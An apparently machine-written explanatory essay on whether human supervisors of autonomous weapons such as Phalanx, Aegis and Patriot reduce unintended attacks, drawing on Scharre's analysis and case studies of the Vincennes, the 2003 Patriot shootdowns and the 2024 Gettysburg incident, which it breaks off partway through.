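# Human supervision of autonomous weapons as a safeguard against unintended attacks

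## Autonomous weapons, their supervisors and unintended attacks

Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without anyone choosing each one. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades, mostly to shoot down missiles approaching a ship or a base, and they usually keep a supervisor at a console who watches the weapon and can stop it. Does a supervisor reduce the risk that the weapon attacks something nobody meant it to attack? If so, what must the supervisor know about the weapon's risks, abilities and limits, and how faithfully must the weapon carry out what its users want?

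An operator supervising an air defence battery in automatic mode might see a new symbol appear on the control van's screen, descending fast towards the base. The computer has labelled it an incoming missile and will launch an interceptor within seconds unless the operator presses the button that holds fire. The operator cannot see the object, and can check the label only against its speed, height and heading and what they remember about which aircraft are due back that evening. Holding fire could let a real missile kill people on the base, but letting the system fire at a mislabelled friendly aircraft may kill its crew.

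### From radar echo to launch

Most air defence systems classify flying objects in roughly the same way. A radar sends out radio pulses and receives the echoes. When successive echoes fit the path of a single object, the computer joins them into a track, which records the object's position, height, speed and heading. It then classifies the track by comparing the object's motion with stored profiles. A ballistic missile falls steeply and very fast, a cruise missile flies low and level, and an aircraft is usually slower and turns more.

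Identifying whose object it is requires other evidence. In an exchange called identification friend or foe (IFF), the system sends a coded radio query, and the transponder on a friendly aircraft returns the right code. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but a missing reply is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a transponder can break and a crew can switch it off or load the wrong code. Operators therefore also check agreed flight corridors, flight plans and radio calls. For each hostile track, the computer estimates where and when the object will strike, ranks it against the others, picks a launcher and calculates a point of interception. After the shot, the radar checks whether the target is still flying, and the system may fire again.

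Short-range guns skip some of these steps. The Phalanx, a radar-guided Gatling gun on many warships, makes no IFF query. Its computer assesses targets by speed and course, and the gun fires on anything that meets the criteria its crew has set. In any of these systems, an early mistake affects every later step. Once the computer has classed an aircraft as a missile, it also ranks it and aims at it as one, so the supervisor sees a consistent but false picture.

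### What the weapon does if the person does nothing

The simplest way to sort these weapons is by what the machine does if the person does nothing. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) applied this test to automated systems in general, including household thermostats.

A semi-autonomous weapon does not attack until a person acts, so that person is "in the loop". For example, the gunner of a Javelin anti-tank missile finds a tank in the sight, locks the missile's infrared seeker onto it and fires. The missile then steers itself towards the tank the gunner picked.

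A supervised autonomous weapon attacks without human approval, but a person "on the loop" can stop it. For example, a Phalanx in automatic mode detects, tracks and fires at incoming missiles until someone halts it.

With a fully autonomous weapon, a person's inaction makes no difference because they cannot monitor the weapon and intervene in time. Israel's Harpy, for example, is a loitering munition, a cross between a drone and a missile. It circles over an area until it finds a radar transmitter to attack. Its crew chooses the area and the types of radar before launch, but not the particular radar it dives into, and they cannot call off the original version.

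The U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) treats supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon because they can select and attack targets with no further human input. Unlike other autonomous weapons, they are designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This definition therefore depends on time, as does Scharre's, which classes a system as fully autonomous if the operator cannot see what it is doing and correct it in time. So a Phalanx whose supervisor has no time to react is fully autonomous for that engagement.

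Some weapons are hard to classify. The Patriot, a ground-based missile system, can either wait for approval or fire unless someone stops it. Its crew picks the mode, so the control type depends on the mode in use. The Department counts homing missiles that find their target only after launch as semi-autonomous, provided the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. If a different vehicle has driven into view by then, the missile may hit it, but the weapon still counts as semi-autonomous. To qualify as semi-autonomous, a weapon also needs a person to select something specific, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A weapon that hunts for "any tank of this model" is autonomous.

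### Which attacks count as unintended

An engagement is an attack by a weapon on a particular target. The U.S. Department of Defense calls an engagement unintended when it strikes people or things that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets" of a U.S. operation. The term also covers collateral damage, the harm to people and things around a target, when it exceeds what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. Four cases show the range of engagements the term covers and where the fault can lie.

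Suppose a supervised battery classifies a returning fighter as a missile and shoots it down. This meets the definition of an unintended attack because nobody wanted that aircraft hit. The machine failed by misclassifying the aircraft, but whether the supervisor also failed depends on what evidence they had against the label and how long they had to use it. An operator who had the flight schedule open and a minute to spare shares in the failure. If the operator had only the label and five seconds, they had no real opportunity to do better, and the rest of the fault lies with whoever arranged the job that way.

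Suppose commanders authorise an attack on an enemy vehicle, a ceasefire takes effect, and the weapon strikes the vehicle an hour later. The United States' *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for UN talks in Geneva, gives a negotiated ceasefire as an example of how an attack on an authorised target can become unintended, because the facts changed between the authorisation and the engagement. On this reading, an attack is intended only if commanders still intend it when it happens. The machine may have worked perfectly, in which case the failure lies with the people who did not pass on the news or did not stop the weapon. If the weapon overran a time limit, or a stop command did not take effect, the machine failed as well.

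Excessive civilian harm around a correct target is harder to classify. Even severe harm does not make an attack unintended if the commander foresaw and accepted it within the law and the rules of engagement, but harm beyond that does. The cause may be mechanical, as when a warhead lands fifty metres from its aim point, or human, as when a planner underestimates how many people are in the building next door. Often it is both, as when sensors miss people in the street and the person approving the strike concludes that the street is empty. On a literal reading of the definition, an engagement is also "unintended" when a commander knowingly accepts unlawful levels of harm, because the damage exceeds what the law allows even though it matches what the commander wanted.

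The definition is hardest to apply when a person chooses the target. Suppose an operator studies a track, concludes that it is an enemy bomber and approves the shot, but the track is an airliner. The attack is better read as unintended, because the operator meant to hit a bomber, even though the operator also meant to hit the object under the cursor. The United States told the Geneva talks that accidental attacks killing civilians or friendly forces are unintended engagements, and the Department lists human error and faulty human-machine interaction among the causes of failure. The 2023 wording also supports this reading. The 2012 version referred only to what "human operators" intended, while the newer one adds commanders, who presumably did not intend to attack an airliner.

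Mistakes that a person approved must count as unintended engagements. Otherwise, adding a person would reduce the number of unintended engagements by definition, and nobody could fairly compare a weapon that waits for approval with one that does not. The fault is the operator's alone if the operator misread correct data, but it is shared if the system supplied the wrong identity and the operator accepted it. The Geneva paper describes an extreme form of this acceptance, in which an operator has control over every function of a weapon but only presses a button by reflex to approve whatever strikes it recommends. The paper argues that such an operator exercises little if any judgement over the use of force.

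### Safety, lawfulness and blame

Arguments about autonomous weapons often confuse the questions of whether a weapon is safe, whether its use is lawful, and who is to blame when it goes wrong. The main subject here is safety, meaning how likely the weapon is to act against its users' intentions and how much damage it can do before somebody corrects it or it stops. Scharre limits his study in the same way. He assumes that autonomous weapons can be used lawfully in at least some settings, such as undersea warfare where no civilians are present, and asks only what makes human control effective.

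Whether a weapon did what its commander intended is a separate question from whether the attack was lawful. If a commander orders a missile strike on a school and the missile hits it, the weapon has worked as intended, but the attack is a crime. When an air defence battery shoots down a fighter from its own side, that is a serious safety failure, but it usually breaks no rule that protects civilians. The United States argues that weapons which do what commanders intend help forces comply with the law of war, which holds as long as the commanders intend to comply.

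Human supervision can settle who is responsible for an accident without making the accident less likely. The operator who had five seconds and a false label, for example, may well have to answer for the aircrew's deaths despite never having had a real chance to prevent them. Anyone who cites the supervisor as a safeguard therefore needs to show that the supervisor changes what the weapon hits.

Firing less does not always improve safety, and neither does giving people more control. A supervisor who halted every engagement would prevent all unintended ones but leave the ship undefended, and the U.S. Department of Defense states that minimising failures does not mean "never engaging targets". Taking control away from a person can also serve that person's intentions. The Geneva paper's example is a U.S. Air Force system that takes over an aircraft when it detects an imminent collision with the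 ground, which no pilot on a routine flight intends, and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed.

### Supervised weapons in service in 2026

The supervised weapons now in service are mainly defensive and mainly target objects rather than people. Phalanx guns protect warships, and a land version protects bases against rockets and mortar shells. The Aegis system on larger warships and the Patriot on land engage missiles and aircraft at much longer range. Crews of both have shot down aircraft by mistake. Tanks carry active protection systems, such as Israel's Trophy and Russia's Arena, which destroy incoming rockets so quickly that crews can supervise them only by deciding when to switch them on. The US directive exempts these defensive supervised weapons from the senior review it requires for most other autonomous weapons.

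Most drones, by contrast, attack only after a human commander decides to. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from a Washington think tank, describes unmanned systems that still depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and reports that a typical strike by one small attack drone in Ukraine involves three to six people. The analysis is inconsistent about exceptions, since it maintains that nobody has fielded a drone that is autonomous from end to end but later states that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems.

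The number of autonomous weapons in existence depends on how the term is defined. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes lethal autonomous weapons as not yet in widespread development, which is hard to reconcile with decades of Phalanx guns unless older defensive systems are excluded. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a critical gap in US policy. CSIS would widen the term to cover software that picks targets and directs other weapons, arguing that the choice to strike is increasingly made in that software rather than in the weapons it directs.

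The American definitions are under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. A week later the US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary about the risk to American and allied troops, and asked what would offset that risk if the new version shortened testing or left commanders and operators less able to exercise judgement over the use of force.

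## The argument that a supervisor limits the damage

Scharre argued in detail for keeping a person who can stop the weapon. Complex systems sometimes fail, however carefully engineers build and test them. Weapons of the same type run the same software, so a fault in one is probably a fault in all of them. A faulty weapon goes on attacking the wrong things until someone stops it or its ammunition runs out, so a person who can stop it limits the harm. In his account, the operator "cannot necessarily prevent failure" and may not notice it until the damage is done, so he does not claim that this person prevents the first wrong attack.

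An American airstrike in Afghanistan in February 2010 is broadly consistent with this argument, although people chose every target. CNA (2018), a US non-profit research organisation, describes how helicopter crews fired on three vehicles because a drone crew had wrongly reported them as a threat. The pilots stopped firing when they saw people running from the vehicles in brightly coloured clothes, which Afghan women often wear. By then the attack had killed or wounded 23 civilians.

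### Why some failures get through

Testing finds many faults but not all. Scharre cites an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of software, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. The F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines, so even at the lowest of these rates it would have about 2,000 errors. Other failures come from situations that nobody thought to test. When eight F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down as they crossed the international date line.

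The sociologist Charles Perrow's normal accident theory, which Scharre applies to weapons, explains such failures in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw. In a tightly coupled system, each failure sets off the next so fast that people have little time to step in. Accidents in these systems may be rare, but over a long enough period some will happen, and designers often cannot calculate the rate in advance.

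Perrow's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A leaking seal let moisture into an unrelated system, which shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve in their pipes closed, and a repair tag hid the warning light. A second valve opened to release pressure and stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators needed eight minutes to find the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to find the open one.

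That accident supports the claim that complex systems fail, but it also counts against relying on a supervisor. Trained operators were watching the plant and could intervene, but they made some mistakes because they did not understand what was happening. A weapon's supervisor has an easier job in one respect. A reactor core stays hot after the chain reaction stops, so the operators had to find the fault and fix it. A missile battery itself does no further damage once it stops firing, so its supervisor only has to recognise that something is wrong.

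Inevitable accidents can still be rare. The U.S. Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE, and by 2003 it had lost no submarine certified under it. Scharre accepts this record but doubts that many armed forces could apply the same standard to every autonomous weapon. Even a low error rate can produce many accidents over enough encounters. If a battery has a one-in-10,000 chance of shooting at each friendly aircraft it encounters, a million such encounters will produce about 100 attacks.

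In war, an enemy also tries to make weapons fail. The enemy can feed a weapon false signals, break into its software or exploit patterns in its behavior, and testers cannot test for tricks that nobody has invented yet.

### From one fault to many wrong shots

Suppose several anti-radar weapons carry the same seeker, which sometimes mistakes a friendly or civilian object for an enemy radar. Scharre uses a case like this to show that the damage from such a fault depends on the weapon carrying the seeker. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its crew has already picked out, so it has little chance to find anything else. A Harpy searches a wide area for over two and a half hours and has many more chances to attack the wrong target, but it can hit only one. A drone that carried several missiles and chose its own targets could stay up for 8 to 24 hours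 and attack until it ran out of missiles. If the drone needed a controller's approval before each launch, the controller could refuse every launch after the first mistaken one.

Damage potential is the harm a failing weapon could do before someone stops it or it runs out of ammunition. Scharre lists what it depends on, including the warhead, the speed of fire, the ammunition, the weapon's reach and the time people take to react. A simple formula covers most of that list:

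damage potential = harm per wrong shot × the smaller of (ammunition carried, shots fired before the halt)

A hypothetical battery carries 16 missiles and fires one every 10 seconds. A fault makes it label friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, and enough of these aircraft are in range for every shot to be wrong. Without a supervisor, it fires all 16 missiles. If a supervisor halts it 45 seconds after the first shot, it has fired five, at 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 seconds. If a person must approve each shot, and approves the first but then notices the error, it fires one.

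| Invented example | Wrong shots, one battery | Wrong shots, ten identical batteries |
|---|---|---|
| No supervisor | 16 | 160 |
| Supervisor halts it after 45 seconds | 5 | 50 |
| Each shot needs approval, and the person notices the first error | 1 | 10 |

A halt is useless once the battery has fired all its missiles. This battery launches its last missile 150 seconds after its first, so a supervisor who takes three minutes to understand the problem would prevent none of the launches. If it fired every two seconds instead, it would be empty after 30 seconds, and the halt at 45 seconds would come too late. Requiring a person to approve each shot has a similar weakness, since someone who never notices the error may approve all 16.

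The figures for ten batteries assume that all of them meet the fault at the same moment. Identical software makes this possible but not certain. The fault might appear only when a particular kind of aircraft flies past at a particular angle, which could happen at different batteries hours apart. The first crew to see the error could then warn the others, and the total might stay at five, or at one. Without anyone watching, no warning goes out and each battery repeats the mistake.

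### Three jobs for one person

According to Scharre, a person using today's weapons can have up to three roles. As an essential operator, the person does something the weapon needs to work properly, such as steering it. As a moral agent, the person judges whether the attack is worth the harm it may do. As a fail-safe, the person stops the weapon if it malfunctions or the situation changes.

On 17 April 1999, an American crew over Serbia was steering a guided weapon by its camera towards the reported position of a radar. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and they saw what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer at the controls turned the weapon into an empty field. The recording later showed the outline of a church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

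The crew would not have needed to steer a satellite-guided bomb. If they could still see the target and call off the attack, they would have lost only their role as essential operator. Airline pilots are already in a similar position, since automation does much of the flying and they mostly stand by in case it fails. The supervisor of a gun that shoots down mortar rounds has few moral judgements to make about the target itself, so the main reason to keep a supervisor there is as a fail-safe.

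Scharre's model for such a design is C-RAM, the American system that protects bases against rockets, artillery shells and mortar rounds. Its radars detect and track incoming rounds. Because friendly aircraft often fly near these bases, the computer marks a no-fire zone around each aircraft. A person then checks each target before the gun engages it, and neither the computer nor the operator can start an attack alone. One C-RAM operator described the job as verifying that the target is a rocket or mortar round and that no friendly aircraft are in the way.

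Requiring a person to approve each shot also keeps one bad engagement from leading straight to another, which normal accident theory calls looser coupling. But C-RAM used this way is a semi-autonomous weapon, so it illustrates the bottom row of the table, not the middle one. Scharre acknowledges that a supervisor who can only interrupt gives weaker protection, because the weapon may fire several wrong shots before the supervisor stops it. He also gives no error rates for C-RAM, so it is an example of a sensible design but not proof that the design works.

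### When a second check adds little

A person who checks a target before the weapon fires may prevent a wrong attack altogether. How often this happens depends on whether the person and the machine make the same mistakes.

Suppose a machine proposes 10,000 attacks and mislabels the target in 100 of them, or 1%. If the person checking the proposals misses 20% of these errors, 20 wrong attacks go ahead (0.2% of the proposals). If the person misses 90% of them, 90 go ahead (0.9%), which is barely better than the 100 that would go ahead with no one checking.

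Testing the machine and the person separately and multiplying their error rates gives the correct combined rate only if the two fail independently, meaning that the person is no worse at spotting errors on the objects that fool the machine than on any others. A person might miss 20% of wrong targets when working without the computer's label, but accept 90% of the ones the computer has mislabelled. The person and the computer may be relying on the same bad radar track, or the label may have persuaded the person.

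The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov could check a machine's warning against other evidence. In September 1983, an early-warning system reported five incoming American nuclear missiles when its satellites had in fact picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov knew the system was new and thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. He also called the ground radar stations, which had detected nothing, as Scharre recounted in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Petrov reported a malfunction. His check would have added very little if the satellite display had been his only evidence.

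Several human sources can also be wrong together, so their agreement is strong evidence only if they would not all be wrong for the same reason. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a platoon of U.S. Army Rangers through a long firefight in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They fired on the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded.

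Engineers call it a common-mode failure when one event defeats several safeguards that seemed separate. At the Fukushima nuclear plant in 2011, an earthquake cut the power from the grid, and the tsunami it caused then flooded 12 of the 13 backup generators. A hacker might both corrupt a weapon's targeting and block the supervisor's stop command. A switch that physically cuts the weapon's power would still work, which is one reason Scharre regards a weapon with its crew beside it as safer than one supervised remotely.

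### People make mistakes too

CNA attributes about half of the civilian casualties that U.S. forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, in which troops mistook civilians for fighters. During major combat in Iraq in 2003, 19 of 109 American casualties came from friendly fire. People chose the targets in most of these attacks, so a human decision does not guarantee that an attack will hit the right target.

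Scharre agrees that people make mistakes, but he thinks thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same time, whereas thousands of identical weapons might. This is probably true of soldiers who see different things and think for themselves. It is less convincing for operators who have the same training and look at the same kind of screen, because one misleading label could fool many of them.

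People also don't always stop after the first wrong shot. Near Nasiriyah in March 2003, American attack aircraft made at least eight attacks on a company of U.S. Marines after hearing that no friendly forces were north of a bridge. About 20 minutes passed before anyone suspected friendly fire and ended the attacks, which killed at least ten Marines. The pilots had full control of their weapons throughout, but no one had yet corrected the false report.

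People may also block attacks that should go ahead. In the invented example with 10,000 proposals, 9,900 are correct. If the person who catches 80 of the machine's 100 errors also rejects 2% of the correct proposals, 198 real missiles get through unless something else stops them. Whether the person reduces the overall damage depends on what those missiles would hit and what the 80 wrong shots would have destroyed. If the person hesitates in a supervised mode, fewer real missiles get through, but the machine fires more wrong shots.

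Ramos still wants people to make the decision in close combat on the ground, even after his own mistake. He thinks AI might have helped him by pointing out contradictions in the reports, but that it cannot judge what a person in a ruined street is doing. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in well-organised airspace. Most supervised weapons today operate in such places, so his argument gives little support for supervising them. The stronger reason to supervise them is that Patriot crews have shot down friendly aircraft even in airspace their own side controlled.

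### Better machines and the chess analogy

Machines may also prevent human mistakes. The United States told the Geneva talks that systems such as the Phalanx hit incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. It added that automating basic tasks can give operators more time to understand the wider situation.

A machine's ability to aim better than any gunner is a good reason to replace the human as essential operator, but it does not settle whether to keep a human as a fail-safe. The machine can still fail badly in a situation its designers never considered. C-RAM, for example, automates both aiming and the protection of friendly aircraft, but a person still checks. The case for keeping the person weakens if machines also get better at catching their own errors, and it then depends on whether the person still notices things the machine misses.

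In 2016 Scharre supported this idea of teamwork with an analogy from chess. In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue computer, the world champion Garry Kasparov introduced a form of the game in which each player uses a computer. Scharre wrote that such teams played better than people or computers alone. In a footnote he conceded that the person added nothing in fast games and might do harm. He added that this would probably become true of slower games too as computers improved.

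As of 2026, the analogy no longer supports his claim. In a 2017 chess tournament open to computers and human-computer teams, a computer playing alone finished first and the best team came third. In correspondence chess, players have days to think and may use computers. Edwards (2023) reported in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that strong correspondence events now regularly end without a win. Edwards had just become world champion with two wins, one of which came from an opponent's clerical error.

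Those draws do not prove that people contribute nothing, since every player has a computer and strong players often draw anyway. In the online discussion *Do humans still provide value in correspondence chess*, a former highly ranked player argued that people still help by finding mistakes in published openings and comparing several programs. Any remaining human advantage is small and takes a lot of time to use, so a supervisor with only a few seconds could not use it.

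Chess played by a human and a machine together is only a loose analogy for human supervision as a fail-safe. In chess, both sides see the whole board, the rules never change, and pieces can't be disguised. The human partner also helps to choose good moves, whereas a weapon's supervisor mainly has to notice when the machine has misinterpreted its surroundings.

### Attacks that leave no time

When many missiles arrive together, a crew that must approve every shot may not keep up. Scharre acknowledges this, and counts at least 30 countries that operate defensive systems with a supervised mode for such attacks. In the example of the invented battery, these countries accept five wrong shots instead of one because they could lose the ship while waiting for approval. He considers the risk easier to accept because these weapons do not target people and their crews are close enough to switch them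 off.

The comparison with a fail-safe is less exact for a ship under missile attack. Braking usually makes a train safer, but a ship that stops firing is in more danger. The supervisor may have only seconds to decide whether the weapon's errors are now worse than the attack. If there is no time for that, the useful human decision comes earlier, when someone chooses whether to switch on the automatic mode and what it may shoot at.

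A human "circuit breaker" has a similar limit. In the flash crash of May 2010, automated trading helped to push American share prices down by almost 10% within minutes, and regulators responded with rules that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Defense One (2015) carried a proposal for "human circuit breakers" that would stop a failing weapon in the same way. But a supervisor can stop only their own side's weapons, whereas a market regulator can stop everyone at once. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that war has no good equivalent of a trading halt. A supervisor can therefore limit the damage from a faulty weapons battery, but cannot stop an exchange in which two opposing forces' automated weapons keep triggering each other.

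### Judging the whole process by its results

CNA proposes that the UN talks focus on reducing attacks on the wrong people instead of on who makes the final decision to fire. It also proposes that states compare how often such attacks happen with autonomous weapons and with other weapons. If they happened less often with autonomous weapons, CNA argues, the law of war might even require using those weapons in some circumstances as a feasible precaution.

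Part of CNA's evidence comes from drones in Afghanistan. They had sharp cameras and precise weapons, and people decided on every strike, yet the rate of incidents that harmed civilians was ten times higher for drones than for crewed aircraft. CNA notes that this result applies to that time and place, and blames a complicated chain of command and poor sharing of information. In the 2010 helicopter attack, for example, analysts watching the drone's video reported children, but the troops on the ground who had to decide never heard about it.

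From 2009 the international force in Afghanistan moved more of its effort to prevent civilian casualties into the planning stage. Planners used surveillance to learn what was normal in an area's daily life, and placed snipers in advance so that troops would have less need for artillery or bombs. Civilian casualties from the force's attacks fell, with no apparent harm to its missions. Several things changed at once, including guidance and training, so the effect of each can't be determined from the figures. Still, the decline suggests that people can prevent wrong attacks during planning, long before the moment of firing.

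It is right to compare results, but they must include the size of each failure. In the invented example, an unsupervised battery fires 16 wrong shots per failure and a supervised one fires five. The unsupervised battery would have to fail less than about a third as often (5 ÷ 16) to cause less harm on average. A count of incidents alone could make it look safer when it was not. Commanders may also fear one failure with 16 wrong shots more than several smaller ones with the same total.

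Rare failures also take a long time to show up. Over 50 engagements, a weapon with a 1% error rate has about a 60% chance of making no mistakes, and one with a 0.2% error rate has about a 90% chance. Fifty clean engagements would therefore do little to show which of the two a military had bought. Expert estimates are not a reliable substitute. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle on any flight at about 1 in 100,000, while its working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. With so few engagements to count, investigators can learn more from how each accident happened than from the accident rate.

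## What happened when supervised air defences shot down the wrong aircraft

Investigators have reconstructed three sets of accidents in enough detail to show what each crew saw, believed and did. The cruiser USS Vincennes destroyed an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot batteries destroyed a British and an American jet in 2003, and the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets in 2024. On both cruisers the captain decided to fire, so those cases are evidence about human decisions based on automated information, not about weapons that fire by themselves. The Patriot cases are closer to autonomous firing because, by one account, a battery launched when the officer in charge had only meant to get it ready.

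### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with Iranian military aircraft. The ship's Aegis radar picked up the airliner almost at once. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at it and killed all 290 people on board.

The crew believed that an Iranian F-14 fighter was diving towards them, but their computer system recorded an aircraft climbing steadily along a civil air route and answering IFF queries with a civil code. Rear Admiral William Fogarty had these recordings when he led the U.S. Navy's investigation (1988).

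The mistake began when the sailor responsible for identifying aircraft reported a different code, in a mode that only military aircraft use and that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. Fogarty thought the code had probably come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because the sailor's equipment was still querying that spot after the airliner had moved on. The sailor also checked a list of airline schedules but missed the flight, which had left 27 minutes late.

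Other members of the crew then reported that the aircraft was descending and gaining speed. Fogarty attributed this to stress and an "unconscious attempt to make available evidence fit a preconceived scenario". The displays made the error easier to make, because the large screens in front of the captain showed each aircraft's position and heading but not its altitude. To learn whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to read its altitude off a small display, wait, and read it again. Aegis also changed the airliner's track number partway through, which may have added to the confusion. One later explanation is that the old number passed to a distant American aircraft that really was descending, so anyone who typed in that number would have read the wrong aircraft's altitude.

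The captain decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship heeled over as it turned hard to aim another at the gunboats. One officer called out that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain raised a hand in acknowledgement. He let the aircraft come closer than the 20 nautical miles at which he had planned to fire. The crew sent repeated radio warnings, most of them on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive, and got no reply. The captain then turned the key that allowed the launch. Aegis can fire automatically, but in this engagement people made the decision and carried it out, and nobody corrected the mistake before the missiles struck.

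Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on what the computer showed. An automatic Aegis might still have shot down the airliner, depending on its settings. It would have fired if the crew had set it to engage any approaching aircraft that failed to give a friendly military reply. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, correctly judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because of its course and because the frigate detected no fighter radar coming from it.

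The Navy also knew that hesitation could be deadly. In May 1987 an Iraqi jet had hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors, and the Stark had not fired in its own defence.

### The Patriot in Iraq, 2003

The US Army sent the Patriot to Iraq to stop ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, noted that the system had no assigned role against aircraft. But crews could fire in self-defence at anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars such as the Patriot's.

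On 23 March a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile heading for the battery, and an IFF query brought no reply. The British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, thought that the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without the aircrew knowing. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could reach headquarters only by relaying voice messages through another battery. The crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They accepted the computer's classification and fired, killing both airmen.

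Failures on both sides contributed to the shootdown. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* lists the silent transponder, the missing equipment and the air defence crew's apparent lack of training. The British board also said that the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited, because the aircraft was about to change course.

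The next day an American F-16 pilot mistook a friendly Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired at its radar. No one died. In this case a person made the wrong identification.

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before any launch, according to *Patriot Wars* by John Hawley (2017), the engineering psychologist who led the Army's study of how Patriot crews had performed. They left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. On 2 April, radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The tactical director, an officer who controlled several batteries from battalion headquarters, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready." The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode and the first available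 launcher fired. Near the predicted meeting point, the interceptor switched on its own seeker, found a U.S. Navy F/A-18, and killed the pilot.

Earlier accounts describe this error differently. The Defense Science Board wrote that the system had classified the aircraft itself as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army had designed the system around its operators, gives the same account. The difference affects what a supervisor could have done. A flight plan or an IFF reply might have exposed the error if the track was the jet, but if the track matched no real object and the jet merely happened to be nearby, the crew had no particular reason to connect the two. Hawley doubts that the crew ever knew for certain that they had hit the F/A-18.

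Sources also disagree about the Patriot's operating mode when it hit the Tornado. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode for both accidents, and his description of the standby order implies that the batteries were already in that mode. The British board described a crew deciding whether to engage, which fits semi-automatic mode at least as well. So it is unclear whether the crew used their minute to approve the shot or let the minute pass without stopping it. The Defense Science Board called the operating protocol "largely automatic" and noted that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, but its description covers the whole campaign and does not settle which mode this crew used.

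Operators can abort a Patriot missile in flight, so the crew could still have stopped the attack on the F/A-18 after launch. An Army board of inquiry recommended formally reprimanding the tactical director for failing to do so. Hawley considered this unwarranted and an obvious case of hindsight, since the crews in both accidents did what the Army had trained them to do.

### What the Defense Science Board found

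The panel warned that there was often too little data to pin down the exact causes, but it identified several weaknesses. The military IFF system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had won enough support to fix it. Patriot, Aegis and the radar aircraft that watch the battlefield did not reliably share what they detected, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Even its closest link, to its battalion headquarters, was sometimes weak.

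The panel also thought the Army was wrong to rely on largely automatic fire in this war, because that method suits a heavy missile attack. In Iraq the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles in 30 days, while coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights through the same skies. The panel recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It still judged the missile defence "a substantial success", since the nine missiles caused no damage or deaths among coalition forces.

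### Where the 18% comes from

Hawley reports that friendly-fire incidents made up about 18% of Patriot engagements in the war. That is two of the 11 engagements by American units, and the other nine were against ballistic missiles. The figure excludes the F-16's attack on the radar, because the Patriot was the target.

The figure is the share of American Patriot engagements that hit friendly aircraft. The chance that a battery would attack a friendly aircraft flying past it was far lower. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 flights, or about one in 20,000, and many of those flights passed more than one battery. The Defense Science Board estimated that Patriot radars could have detected friendly aircraft millions of times.

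Both numbers are based on the same two accidents. Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one, so even a very rare classification error could account for a large share of the batteries' few shots. A supervisor in that war therefore had good reason to doubt any "missile" label, however well the system had done in tests. The 18% is also imprecise because it comes from only 11 engagements, and its standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 2% to 52%.

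### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Gettysburg was responsible for air defence around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking ships with drones and missiles. On the evening of 21 December 2024 the carrier launched strikes on Yemen. The Gettysburg then lost its connection to Link 16, the network over which American ships and aircraft share their positions, for about three hours. The Houthis retaliated sooner than expected, and the strike group sent some of the strike jets to defend against drones. That decision surprised the Gettysburg's captain so much that he called his superiors to object, according to Air Force Times, which drew on the Navy's 152-page investigation.

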